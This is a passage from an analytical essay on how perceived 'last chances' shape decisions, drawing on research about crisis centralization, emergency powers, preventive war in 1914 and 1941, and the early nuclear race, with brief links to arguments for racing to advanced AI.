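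Leaders may also take a desperate risk while judging the plan's chances accurately. Suppose that the option in the earlier example is certain to close and that its closing would mean a loss of 50. Launching is then better than waiting whenever the program has more than a 25% chance of success. A government that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose 40 by launching and 50 by waiting, so it should launch. Some of the leaders who chose war in 1914 and 1941 seem to have reasoned this way. An observer could not tell from the decision alone whether such a government had overrated its plan.

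The government may instead be wrong about what happens if it waits. Suppose the 30% estimate is right, but the option has only a 40% chance of closing, and a perfect study will arrive if it stays open. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −2, compared with −40 for launching. If the government launches, it ends up 38 worse off because it was too sure that the option would close, even though it judged the program accurately. Advisers who only checked whether the plan was too optimistic would miss this error.

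## Does a perceived emergency concentrate authority?

A government is more likely to notice that it has misjudged a plan or a date if people outside the leader's circle can question both. A sense of emergency could weaken that check by leaving decisions to fewer people. Organizations often respond to emergencies this way, though less regularly than early researchers believed. Governments usually gain power in an emergency, but how much of it they keep afterward is harder to establish.

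### What a crisis does to an organization

The political scientist Charles Hermann set out the classic account of organizational crisis in a 1963 article that Boin reprinted in *Crisis Management* (2008). He defined a crisis as a situation that threatens an organization's most important values, leaves it little time to respond, and was not foreseen by anyone there. A last-chance claim about AI includes the threat and the shortage of time but usually not the surprise, since people have been warning of the same dangers for years. Findings about sudden crises may therefore apply only partly to such claims.

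Hermann expected a crisis to reduce the number of information channels and cause a "contraction of authority". Decisions might move up the hierarchy, fewer people might take part in them, or the same few people might have to make more of them. He drew partly on Dean Pruitt's research in the US State Department, which found that the more a problem endangered American objectives, the more coordination it required and the higher the rank of the official who had to approve the response. When time was short, however, staff consulted fewer people. Time pressure seems to have narrowed the range of advice in that department more than danger did.

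Contraction also puts more stress on the people left in charge, which can stop them from looking for alternatives. Hermann cites an anthropologist who ended up in charge on a Polynesian island during a series of disasters. The anthropologist did not think of the obvious long-term solution, having people leave the island, until several days after the crisis. Hermann says such cases are illustrative but not conclusive.

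Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed the threat-rigidity thesis in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argued that under threat, individuals, groups and organizations take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, and so fall back on what they already do best. This may be the right response to a familiar problem, but it makes matters worse when conditions have changed so much that old lessons no longer apply.

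Staw and colleagues predict that a group will unite behind its leaders when it blames an outside source for the threat and believes it can prevail. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predict more dissent and looser control. People who argue for racing China to superintelligence name an outside rival and say the United States can win, so their argument fits the conditions for centralization well. A warning that a country's own companies are about to build something uncontrollable fits them less well. Nobody appears to have tested whether the two arguments have these different effects.

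Some later experiments support the basic thesis. In one, 27 teams of three worked on a complicated planning problem, and some of the teams believed that the oxygen level in the room might drop during the task. It never did, but those teams processed less information, held fewer discussions and had more controlling leaders than the others.

Evidence from a real company is more ambiguous. *Social Networks Under Stress* (Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg, 2016) analyzed about 22 million instant messages from a hedge fund whose 184 employees corresponded with thousands of outside contacts. When a stock's price moved sharply, employees discussing it relied more on colleagues they already talked to often, and a smaller share of their contacts were outsiders. But more employees than usual joined the discussion, and most of these patterns returned to normal within a day or two. The messages show where information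 went but not who had the authority to decide, so they support only the part of the thesis about information.

DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of work on threat rigidity and found that researchers had often strayed from the thesis's assumptions and core arguments. They call for clearer evidence on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. The thesis is therefore a plausible account of a common reaction, but we can't use it to estimate how likely any particular government is to react that way.

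### Groupthink and its critics

Even a small group of leaders could make good decisions if its members challenged one another. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that close-knit groups under pressure often fail to do this because they value agreement more than testing the plan. His examples included the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He contrasted it with the Cuban missile crisis, when many of the same advisers argued more openly.

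In Janis's account, such a group overestimates its strength and morality and holds crude stereotypes of its opponents. Members censor their own doubts and take silence for agreement, and some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. As a result, the group considers few alternatives, neglects the risks of its preferred plan and does not reconsider options it has rejected. Failing to reconsider would be particularly harmful after a last-chance claim, because waiting is usually the first option people reject.

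Critics object that Janis started mostly from notorious failures and then looked for signs of excessive agreement, which historians could probably also find before many successes. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve, 1992) reports that experiments had given Janis's theory of groupthink only weak support, and describes three new ones. Groups made poor decisions when the researchers made them more cohesive and threatened their members' self-esteem, but they made better decisions if they also had an excuse ready in case they performed badly. This suggests that members were protecting the group's image, which is a different motive from wanting to agree with friends.

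*Groupthink*, a 1984 laboratory test, also gave mixed results. Groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, and highly cohesive groups without adequate decision procedures tended to make the worst. If that is right, close relationships between leaders are less dangerous when the leaders have a proper method for comparing options.

Staw and colleagues raised a different problem. All of Janis's cases involved an external threat, and the threat itself may have caused the failures he attributed to cohesion. This explanation would be more worrying for last-chance framing, because replacing a group of old friends with strangers would not remove the threat.

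### Crises that push authority downward

By the early 1990s, many researchers assumed that crises centralize decisions. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin challenged this in *Crisis Decision Making* (1993). They pointed out that the first wave of research had concentrated on American presidents and the European monarchs of 1914, whose crises naturally reached the top of government. Domestic emergencies and disasters were often quite different.

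After an explosion crippled the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, understood the danger sooner than the flight managers, who still hoped for a moon landing. Ground control gradually gave the astronauts a larger role in bringing the craft home. During Dutch riots in the early 1980s, police commanders who needed reinforcements were supposed to apply through the mayor, the provincial governor and the Home Office. Instead, they called other forces directly and got permission afterward.

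Overload, like haste, can lead leaders to delegate authority. In December 1975, Dutch ministers were already dealing with hostages on a hijacked train when a second group seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. National plans called for central control of any response to terrorism, but the ministers gave the city's mayor a prominent role. American presidents since Eisenhower have delegated authority in advance, allowing some commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an attack disabled Washington.

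Central control can also prevent any response. At the Heizel stadium in Brussels in 1985, where 39 people died, police officers saw fans attacking the neighboring section but had no orders to intervene. They could not reach their commander, and the rules did not let them contact anyone higher.

't Hart and colleagues also found leaders who deliberately left decisions to others and agencies that insisted a crisis was someone else's responsibility. Rivalry between agencies often worsened, because each expected its performance to affect its future budget. A new command center may therefore look like centralization on an organization chart when it is only a place for agencies to bargain.

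These cases complicate Hermann's view of short decision time. Authority tends to move down to people on the spot when they have only minutes to act, because nobody has time to consult the center, while leaders who have days or months can centralize decisions. Last-chance claims about AI mostly concern months or years, so they resemble the foreign policy crises that inspired the centralization thesis more than the disasters that count against it.

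Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the thesis on a much smaller scale. They told 78 students at a US Navy technical school that each would work with a partner, who appeared on video as either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. In each of 25 rounds, the student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer and then made a final choice. Neither answer was clearly correct, and the partner usually disagreed. Some students were also told that a little tear gas would be released into the room, which never happened, and that only their own score would count for the team.

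| Student's position | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Outranked by partner | 57% | 41% |
| Outranked partner | 73% | 60% |

Under stress, the higher-ranking students deferred more, by almost as much as the lower-ranking students did. If stress centralized authority, the higher-ranking students should have held more firmly to their own answers. Leaders under stress may therefore be more willing to listen than the thesis implies.

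But a leader who accepts help with a puzzle still has the power to decide, and the students had no plan or reputation to defend. The rise in deference among subordinates is also worrying, because even a leader who is willing to hear objections may not hear any. Driskell and Salas describe a flight simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control.

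Whether centralization helps is a separate question. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) uses data on companies in ten OECD countries and on American establishments. In the sectors that suffered most in the Great Recession, firms that had already delegated more power from headquarters outperformed centralized ones, probably because local knowledge becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly. Because the firms had chosen their structures years earlier, the result does not show what happens when an organization changes its structure during a crisis.

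In *Asymmetry in structural adaptation*, 93 teams of four took part in a command-and-control simulation and had to switch from dispersed to central decision-making or the reverse. The teams that centralized had more trouble adapting. An official who proposes to put a dispersed research effort under one command because time is short should expect the change itself to take some time.

### Do governments give emergency powers back?

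Organizations can often return to normal quickly, as the hedge fund did. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments do so only partly. He described a ratchet in which government expands during a war or depression, then shrinks when the crisis ends, but stays larger than it would otherwise have been. In his account, officials prefer controls and conscription to taxes during a crisis because taxes would reveal the costs. People then grow used to the new powers, and the groups that benefit from them resist repeal.

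Emergency measures in the United States have sometimes outlasted the emergencies that prompted them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in the First World War, and President Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the country's banks. The government began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War and still does. In 1973, a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared national emergency continuously since 1933, and that about 470 provisions of federal law gave the president special powers during a national emergency.

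Federal spending, however, mostly fell back after the Second World War. It rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% at the wartime peak, then fell to about 12% by 1948. Higgs can fairly reply that the important growth is in what governments may do, which spending figures don't measure, but this makes the theory harder to test. Government also grew a great deal in Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, so at least part of the growth that followed crises elsewhere might have happened anyway.

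Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. That increase is relative, so if the usual risk were 4% a year, it would be 7% during an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without a measurable decline in democracy.

The larger difficulty is that troubled countries declare more emergencies. Suppose declarations had no effect, and democracy declined in 8% of years in troubled countries and 3% of years in calm ones. If troubled countries made up 80% of the years under emergency but only 20% of other years, the risk of decline would be 7% with an emergency and 4% without, which is also a 75% increase. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they can't fully account for troubles missing from the data, or for leaders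 who declare an emergency because they already intend to weaken their opponents. The result is therefore good evidence that emergencies predict democratic decline, but weaker evidence that they cause it.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt avoid part of this difficulty in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) by comparing the rules that countries had before a disaster. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which are supposed to help governments save lives. But Bjørnskov and Voigt found that after natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. The effect was larger where emergencies were easier to declare.

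They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries that give the executive generous emergency powers may also be worse governed in other ways, which would raise the death toll whatever their constitutions allowed. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a stronger executive automatically responds better.

### What happened to the COVID-19 powers

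The pandemic allowed a better comparison because the same danger reached nearly every country within a few months. Roughly half of the world's governments declared a state of emergency, and much of the public accepted the restrictions. Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed people in 15 countries and found that those facing greater health risks were more willing to give up civil liberties. We would expect this if a sense of danger makes people accept more centralization, but the survey alone doesn't show that they accepted more than the danger justified.

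Many governments limited their emergency measures to controlling COVID-19, but others also silenced journalists or sidelined parliaments. Amanda Edgell and colleagues, in *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), recorded such violations of democratic standards in 144 countries and found no clear sign that they reduced deaths. Undercounted deaths make that comparison uncertain, especially in countries that punished journalists for reporting them. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that an effective response required these abuses.

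Most pandemic emergencies ended, which we would not expect from a strict reading of Higgs. Hungary is the best-known exception. In March 2020, its parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament ended this power in June, but the government later declared new emergencies. In 2022, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of emergency in response to a war in a neighboring country. The government then replaced the pandemic emergency with one based on the war in Ukraine, and was still renewing that emergency in 2025.

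### Who can review, limit and end the new authority?

Some centralization is useful coordination. A national government can buy vaccines for everyone or move patients from full hospitals to emptier ones, and it would do these things worse if every region had a veto. The size of a new power is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last. Better guides are who can examine its use, who can keep it to its original purpose, and who can take it away without the holder's consent.

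Formal limits on emergency powers can be misleading. The House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary parts of Britain's Coronavirus Act, most of which expired after two years. But these votes, the most visible review, did not cover the most intrusive powers. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which let them bring urgent rules into force before Parliament had voted. Hungary's parliament could revoke the government's emergency powers at any time, but Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats.

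Emergency powers can also remain in force after a state of emergency ends. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and lifted it nearly two years later, just after parliament had written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. A count of declared emergencies would miss the powers that remained.

In the United States, Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Congress used the same procedure to end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden signed the resolution. Presidents have renewed the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Expiry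 dates can help, but they are a weak limit if the holder of the power can extend them alone. The problem is harder with proposals for a single AGI project, because if the project achieved a decisive strategic advantage, there might be nobody able to end its authority.

India shows how much the power to end an emergency matters. Indira Gandhi declared one in 1975, shortly after a court voided her election to parliament, and her government jailed opponents and censored the press. In 1977 she called an election and lost. The next government amended the constitution to make emergencies harder to declare. "Internal disturbance" was no longer sufficient grounds, and parliament had to approve a declaration within a month by a two-thirds vote.

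## What happened when leaders thought time was against them?

Some leaders have gone to war because they expected their country to get weaker and thought this was their last chance to fight on good terms. Political scientists call this preventive war. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which leaders launch because they believe the enemy is about to attack.

Jack Levy, who has studied the subject since the 1980s, defines preventive war as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. The motive is stronger when leaders expect to fall far behind, think a later war is likely, and believe their odds of winning are much better now. Levy prefers to treat this motive as one of several causes of a war. For example, Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because a large arms deal was about to make Egypt stronger, but he doesn't think the deal alone explains the war.

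### Why a rising country's promises may not help

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to reach a settlement that leaves both better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that they may fight anyway because of what he calls a commitment problem. A rising country may sincerely offer good terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to demand more.

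Suppose two countries, A and B, share a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining yield and give the rest to the winner. A has a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance from next year on, because B is growing. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to A and 0.3 × 80 = 24 to B. A lasting deal that gave 65 to A and 35 to B would be better for both.

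But B would not keep that deal. Next year, with 90 still to come, B could expect 0.7 × 72 = 50.4 from a war, so it would break any promise that left it with less. The most A could count on after this year is therefore 90 − 50.4 = 39.6. Even if B gave up its whole share of this year's yield, A would get only 49.6 by keeping the peace. A does better to fight, even though both governments know the war will destroy 20.

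| Version of the example | Fighting now is worth to A | Most that A can get from peace | Better for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance falls to 30%, war destroys 20% | 56 | 49.6 | War |
| A's chance falls to 50%, war destroys 20% | 56 | 64 | Peace |
| A's chance falls to 30%, war destroys 40% | 42 | 62.2 | Peace |

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that when countries care about the distant future, war is rational for the declining one if the advantage of fighting now rather than later exceeds what the war would destroy. The shift in power must therefore be large and fast relative to the damage a war would do. A leader who exaggerates a rival's growth or underestimates that damage can mistake the second or third version in the table for the first.

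In this account, the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it also fears an attack. The problem is hard to solve by talking because it can arise even when neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon points out that a rising country can sometimes avoid a war by limiting its own strength or giving some of it away. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make similar gains, partly for this reason.

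The plan in *Situational Awareness* to offer China a settlement from a position of strength has the same weakness. If the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, it could break the settlement whenever it liked, and Chinese leaders would know this before the advantage existed.

### A laboratory test

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's model with 72 students playing for money. In each round, one player offered another a share of a $1 prize. The second player could accept the offer, or reject it and start a "war". A war cost both players 20 cents, and a lottery decided who got the whole prize in that round and every later one. The second player had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only a 30% chance afterward. The chance that each round would lead to another was 70% in some sessions and 30% in others.

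A longer game should make cooperation harder here, because the second player will probably have to bargain from weakness for longer. In theory, that player should reject every first-round offer in the longer game but accept any offer above about 73 cents in the shorter one. In other settings, a longer future often helps people cooperate because they can reward and punish each other.

Once the students had some experience, they rejected 61% of first-round offers of 70 cents or more in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one. Across offers of every size, the difference was smaller (63% against 51%) and may be due to chance. Inexperienced players showed no overall difference. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, a separate experiment based on a different model, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) also found that people chose risky conflict more often when the future mattered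 more.

People can therefore learn to fight before they weaken, though they follow the theory only roughly. The students knew exactly when and by how much their odds would worsen. Governments have to guess, and the German and Japanese governments were partly wrong.

### Germany in 1914

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told Kaiser Wilhelm II at a meeting in December 1912 that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better". The navy wanted more time, and the meeting ended without a decision to fight. In the spring of 1914, according to the foreign minister, Moltke said that Germany should wage a preventive war while it could "still more or less pass the test". Dominic Tierney quotes this conversation in *The Iron Dice* (2024), a study of fatalism and war.

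Moltke worried about Russia, which was recovering quickly from its defeat by Japan in 1905. A new program would add more than 400,000 men to the Russian army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry troops toward Germany faster. The German war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize, so faster Russian mobilization would make it unworkable.

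Moltke was right that Russia was getting stronger and that his plan would soon stop working. Even if Russia never attacked, Germany had reason to worry that a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and perhaps destabilize Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Fearon argues that Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back, because Austria-Hungary could not have enforced the promise.

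But German leaders also assumed that France and Russia were determined to surround and destroy Germany, although the two had repeatedly failed to support each other in earlier crises. They overlooked how far French and Russian rearmament was a response to their own. Losing the war plan would not necessarily have left Germany insecure, since it could have planned to defend its borders or tried to improve relations with one of its rivals. The plan was unreliable even in 1914, when the French and British stopped the German advance at the Marne within six weeks.

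After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the Austrian heir on 28 June 1914, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Historians disagree about how much fear of Russia drove this decision. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a major war so that Germany could expand. Other historians think that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk, hoping for a diplomatic victory or a short war confined to the Balkans. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments that stumbled into the war.

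Germany's fear of Russia fits the calculated-risk account best. It could make leaders willing to accept a general war if their gamble failed, even if war was not their aim. Bethmann hoped to contain the crisis during its first weeks, and German officials dismissed Russian warnings as bluster, which suggests that they did not expect every step to lead to war. In 1917 Bethmann agreed that the conflict had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". This supports the preventive account, but by then he had good reason to present the war as a response to danger.

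Scholars also dispute whether other governments thought 1914 was a good year to fight. Jack Snyder argued in 2014 that it was "everyone's favored year for war", and Levy questioned this in an exchange with him the following year. If Russia was going to be much stronger by 1917, it had an obvious reason to wait.

### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also stopped trading. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. Its reserves would last about two years, and the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, complained in October that his ships were burning 400 tons an hour.

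Japan's leaders made the main decisions at imperial conferences, formal meetings attended by Emperor Hirohito. On 6 September they agreed to finish preparing for war by late October, and to decide on war if talks with Washington showed no prospect of success by early October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe could not get a deal and resigned. Under his successor, Hideki Tojo, the leaders met on 5 November, extended the talks until the end of the month and planned an attack for early December. They approved the war at a last conference on 1 December.

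Although the leaders had up to two years, they set a deadline a few weeks away. They had some military reasons for this, since seasonal weather would make landings in Southeast Asia harder and they needed enough fuel to seize the Dutch oil fields. But the deadline also left the diplomats little time.

Few of these leaders were confident of winning a long war. Nagano thought the navy could fight well for two years but would not predict the outcome after that. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned Konoe that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that. A Japanese report in the fall put the country's war production at a tenth of America's. According to Tierney, the army accepted the findings but ordered every copy of the report destroyed because the findings contradicted the will of the state.

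Nagano compared Japan to a seriously ill patient who needed an extremely dangerous operation. This resembles the earlier example of a government that knows its plan will probably fail but expects waiting to be even worse. Japan was running out of fuel, and American shipyards were building far more warships than Japan could. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Japan's leaders were therefore right that time was against them, as long as Japan kept its existing policy.

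But Japan could have changed that policy. The embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, and withdrawing from Indochina and making concessions over China might have restored the oil supply. Japanese leaders considered the American terms humiliating, and Tojo feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation". He may have underestimated how much Japan would have kept if it had given way. Around three million Japanese people died in the war and Japan lost its empire, yet it later became rich without one. It did so under American protection and with far more open trade, so this doesn't prove that giving way in 1941 would have worked as well.

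The claim that war would solve Japan's problem was even weaker. Japanese leaders hoped that early defeats would persuade the United States to negotiate, and that Germany would defeat Britain or the Soviet Union. On 5 December, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Soviet forces began a counteroffensive outside Moscow that drove the Germans back. If Japan had waited a few weeks, it would have used up some fuel, but its leaders would have learned that their most important ally was in trouble. Nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds, but information like this can make waiting worthwhile.

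### When leaders believe war is inevitable

Tierney thinks that fatalism, the belief that one has little or no control over events, helped turn these fears into wars. By late July 1914, Bethmann felt "a fate greater than human power" hanging over Europe. Japanese officials compared their country to a fish in a pond that someone was slowly draining. Tierney argues that fatalism spares leaders the pain of feeling responsible for a disaster, so it becomes more attractive as a destructive war approaches. He expects the most extreme fatalism in undemocratic governments, where critics have less chance to challenge it.

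Believing that war is inevitable is dangerous when leaders also think their chance of winning is shrinking. Suppose victory is worth 100, defeat is worth −100, and fighting subtracts another 50 whoever wins. A country with a 60% chance of winning now can expect 60 − 40 − 50 = −30 from a war. If it waits three years and its chance falls to 50%, a war will be worth −50. Leaders who are sure war will come therefore have a reason to fight now, even though the country would lose nothing if no war ever came.

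Let *c* be the probability that war comes later. Waiting is worth −50*c*, so fighting now is better only if *c* is above 60%. Leaders who put the probability at 40% should wait, even if they are sure their country is declining. Leaders who consider war certain should attack, because they expect to fight either way and are only choosing the date. Their attack then appears to confirm that war was inevitable. Believing that war is certain also makes it easy to dismiss a rival's peace offers as stalling.

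Tierney argues that the same leader can be fatalistic about whether a war will happen and confident about how to fight it. Fatalism may therefore be compatible with the Rubicon theory, in which leaders become overconfident as war draws near. Yamamoto opposed a war with the United States, then worked energetically on the details of the Pearl Harbor attack. His staff fitted torpedoes with wooden fins to make them work in the shallow harbor. Bethmann saw the First World War as fate, but predicted it would be over in three or four months.

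Tierney contrasts these leaders with Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, and President Franklin Roosevelt in 1941. Grey kept proposing conferences even when war was close. Roosevelt suggested a six-month truce and a loan to Japan, and told Tokyo that "there is no last word between friends". Neither prevented war. Tierney thinks both may have exaggerated their influence, while German and Japanese leaders, who had more power to prevent war, denied having any.

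The comparison supports Tierney's theory, but four governments are too few to establish it. The two fatalistic governments were planning to fight or risking a war, while the other two were trying to prevent one. Leaders who have decided to attack have the greatest need for an excuse, so the decision may have produced some of the fatalism. Tierney replies that the leaders spoke this way in private too, which is good evidence that they meant it. But people can also make excuses to themselves, so the leaders may have come to believe this only after they decided to attack.

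Tierney suggests that fatalism and a perceived window may together be enough to cause a war. But Moltke held both beliefs in December 1912, and Germany stayed at peace for another year and a half. The people with the power to decide also have to share the beliefs, and the German chancellor came to share them only during the crisis.

### Windows that nobody used

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Even if he was right, studying only wars can't show how often fear of decline leads to one. Suppose leaders feared decline before eight of ten wars and during 72 of 90 similar periods that stayed peaceful. The fear would be equally common in both groups, so it wouldn't help predict war.

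In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump through Them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow defined a window as a period in which a state has a significant military advantage over an adversary. Germany had one in 1905, when Russia had just lost its war with Japan and could do little to help France. German leaders did not attack, although their odds were probably much better than in 1914. Tierney's explanation is that a window alone is not enough to make a state attack, but another possible reason is that Germany had no ally in immediate danger in 1905.

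Otto von Bismarck, who led Germany until 1890, also resisted senior officers who argued for preventive war, both as France rebuilt its army after losing to Prussia in 1871 and when tension with Russia rose in 1887. He had once said that no government expecting war would let its enemy choose the moment, but he became more cautious over time. He compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death" (quoted by Tingley from Levy's work). American leaders later did not use their nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

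Randall Schweller reported in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that power shifts had only sometimes led to war, and that no democracy had ever started a preventive one. Israel's attack in 1956 is a possible exception, depending on how much weight one gives the preventive motive. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a later one, since the US government argued that it could not safely wait for Iraq to obtain nuclear weapons. Inspectors later found that Iraq had no active program to build them.

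Waiting can also mean missing a real opportunity. In March 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that treaties required to stay demilitarized. France had the stronger army, but its generals overestimated the German force and its government did not act. Germany conquered France four years later. A French attack in 1936 might have stopped Hitler with little fighting or started a long war, and historians can't be sure which. Still, the example shows that not every argument for acting early is a delusion.

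After the Second World War, France found a safer answer to the return of German power. Many French politicians feared West German rearmament in the early 1950s, and in 1954 their parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army. Later that year, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and agreed to place its new forces under NATO command. American, British and French troops stayed in the country. Fear of the Soviet Union made this easier to accept, but the arrangement also gave France a promise that outsiders could enforce, which Russia could not offer Austria-Hungary in 1914.

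## What did now-or-never arguments do in nuclear strategy?

The generals of 1914 and the admirals of 1941 applied now-or-never reasoning to railways, ships and fuel. From 1940 on, scientists and officials in Britain and the United States applied it to nuclear weapons, where a mistake in either direction could do far more harm. Governments have since declassified many of their secret estimates, so we can compare how long people believed they had left to act with what their rivals were actually doing.

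### The race against a German bomb

Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that an atomic bomb was probably feasible. They admitted that they had no evidence of a German project, but the physics was public. No shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so they thought the best reply to a German one was a threat to use another. Making the material would take at least several months, so they argued that if Britain waited for proof that Germany had the bomb, it would be too late to start.

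Frisch and Peierls were careful about what they didn't know. They suggested checking on German purchases of uranium and on the whereabouts of the chemist best able to separate it. They also proposed separating a small sample first, to find out how much uranium a bomb needed. They guessed about a pound, but the bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 140 pounds.

Albert Einstein had signed a similar warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved a full program in October 1941. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, as saying the whole project was "built on fear" that Germany would get the bomb first.

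In June 1942, German officials and physicists estimated that an atomic bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash program. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) adds that neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious program during the war. The Manhattan Project used 0.4% of American output in 1944, and the United States had no competitor for most of the project.

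The Allies learned late in the war that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The Alsos mission followed their armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In June 1944, two physicists in Rome guessed that a German bomb would take at least ten years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In November, eight months before the first American test, the mission captured German papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, who called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no bomb and lagged far behind in reactor research.

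Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building one. *Rotblat Account* explains that he had joined to stop a Nazi victory and saw no purpose in staying. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Most of the colleagues who shared his concerns stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. In his view, most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

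The decision to start was sound. Even the Bulletin article, which presents the project as a mistaken race, accepts that scientists were right to push for it in 1942, given what they knew. The decision to continue in 1945 is harder to judge. The war with Japan was a serious but different reason, and American leaders do not seem to have reconsidered the project when the original reason disappeared. Secrecy made reconsidering it less likely. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

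*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons from the period for AI, suggests that the scientists' campaign may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. Nobody can verify that figure, but Soviet spies did copy a great deal from the Manhattan Project, which helped Moscow test its own bomb four years after the war. The United States had kept racing Germany after Germany dropped out, and its work shortened the time before it faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

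### War while only one side had the bomb

From August 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and informed people knew this would not last. Some of them concluded that the United States should settle matters with the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, made the best-known version of this argument. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, shows that Russell's proposal was conditional. From 1945 to 1947 he wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy, and he expected them to give in. In December 1947 he said that if they refused, the world might survive the war "provided this is done soon". By May 1948 he wrote privately that he did not think they would yield without war. In November he said that if Soviet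 policy stayed as aggressive as it was, the alternatives were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far more terrible war afterward, or submission.

Perkins reads that last statement as a comparison of outcomes, not a call to attack. Even so, Russell left out the actual outcome, four decades of armed peace. An early war is much easier to defend when the only alternatives considered are a worse war and surrender. In a 1959 BBC interview quoted in The Spectator (1996), Russell agreed that he had advocated preventive war and said he did not repent of it.

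According to American Heritage's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

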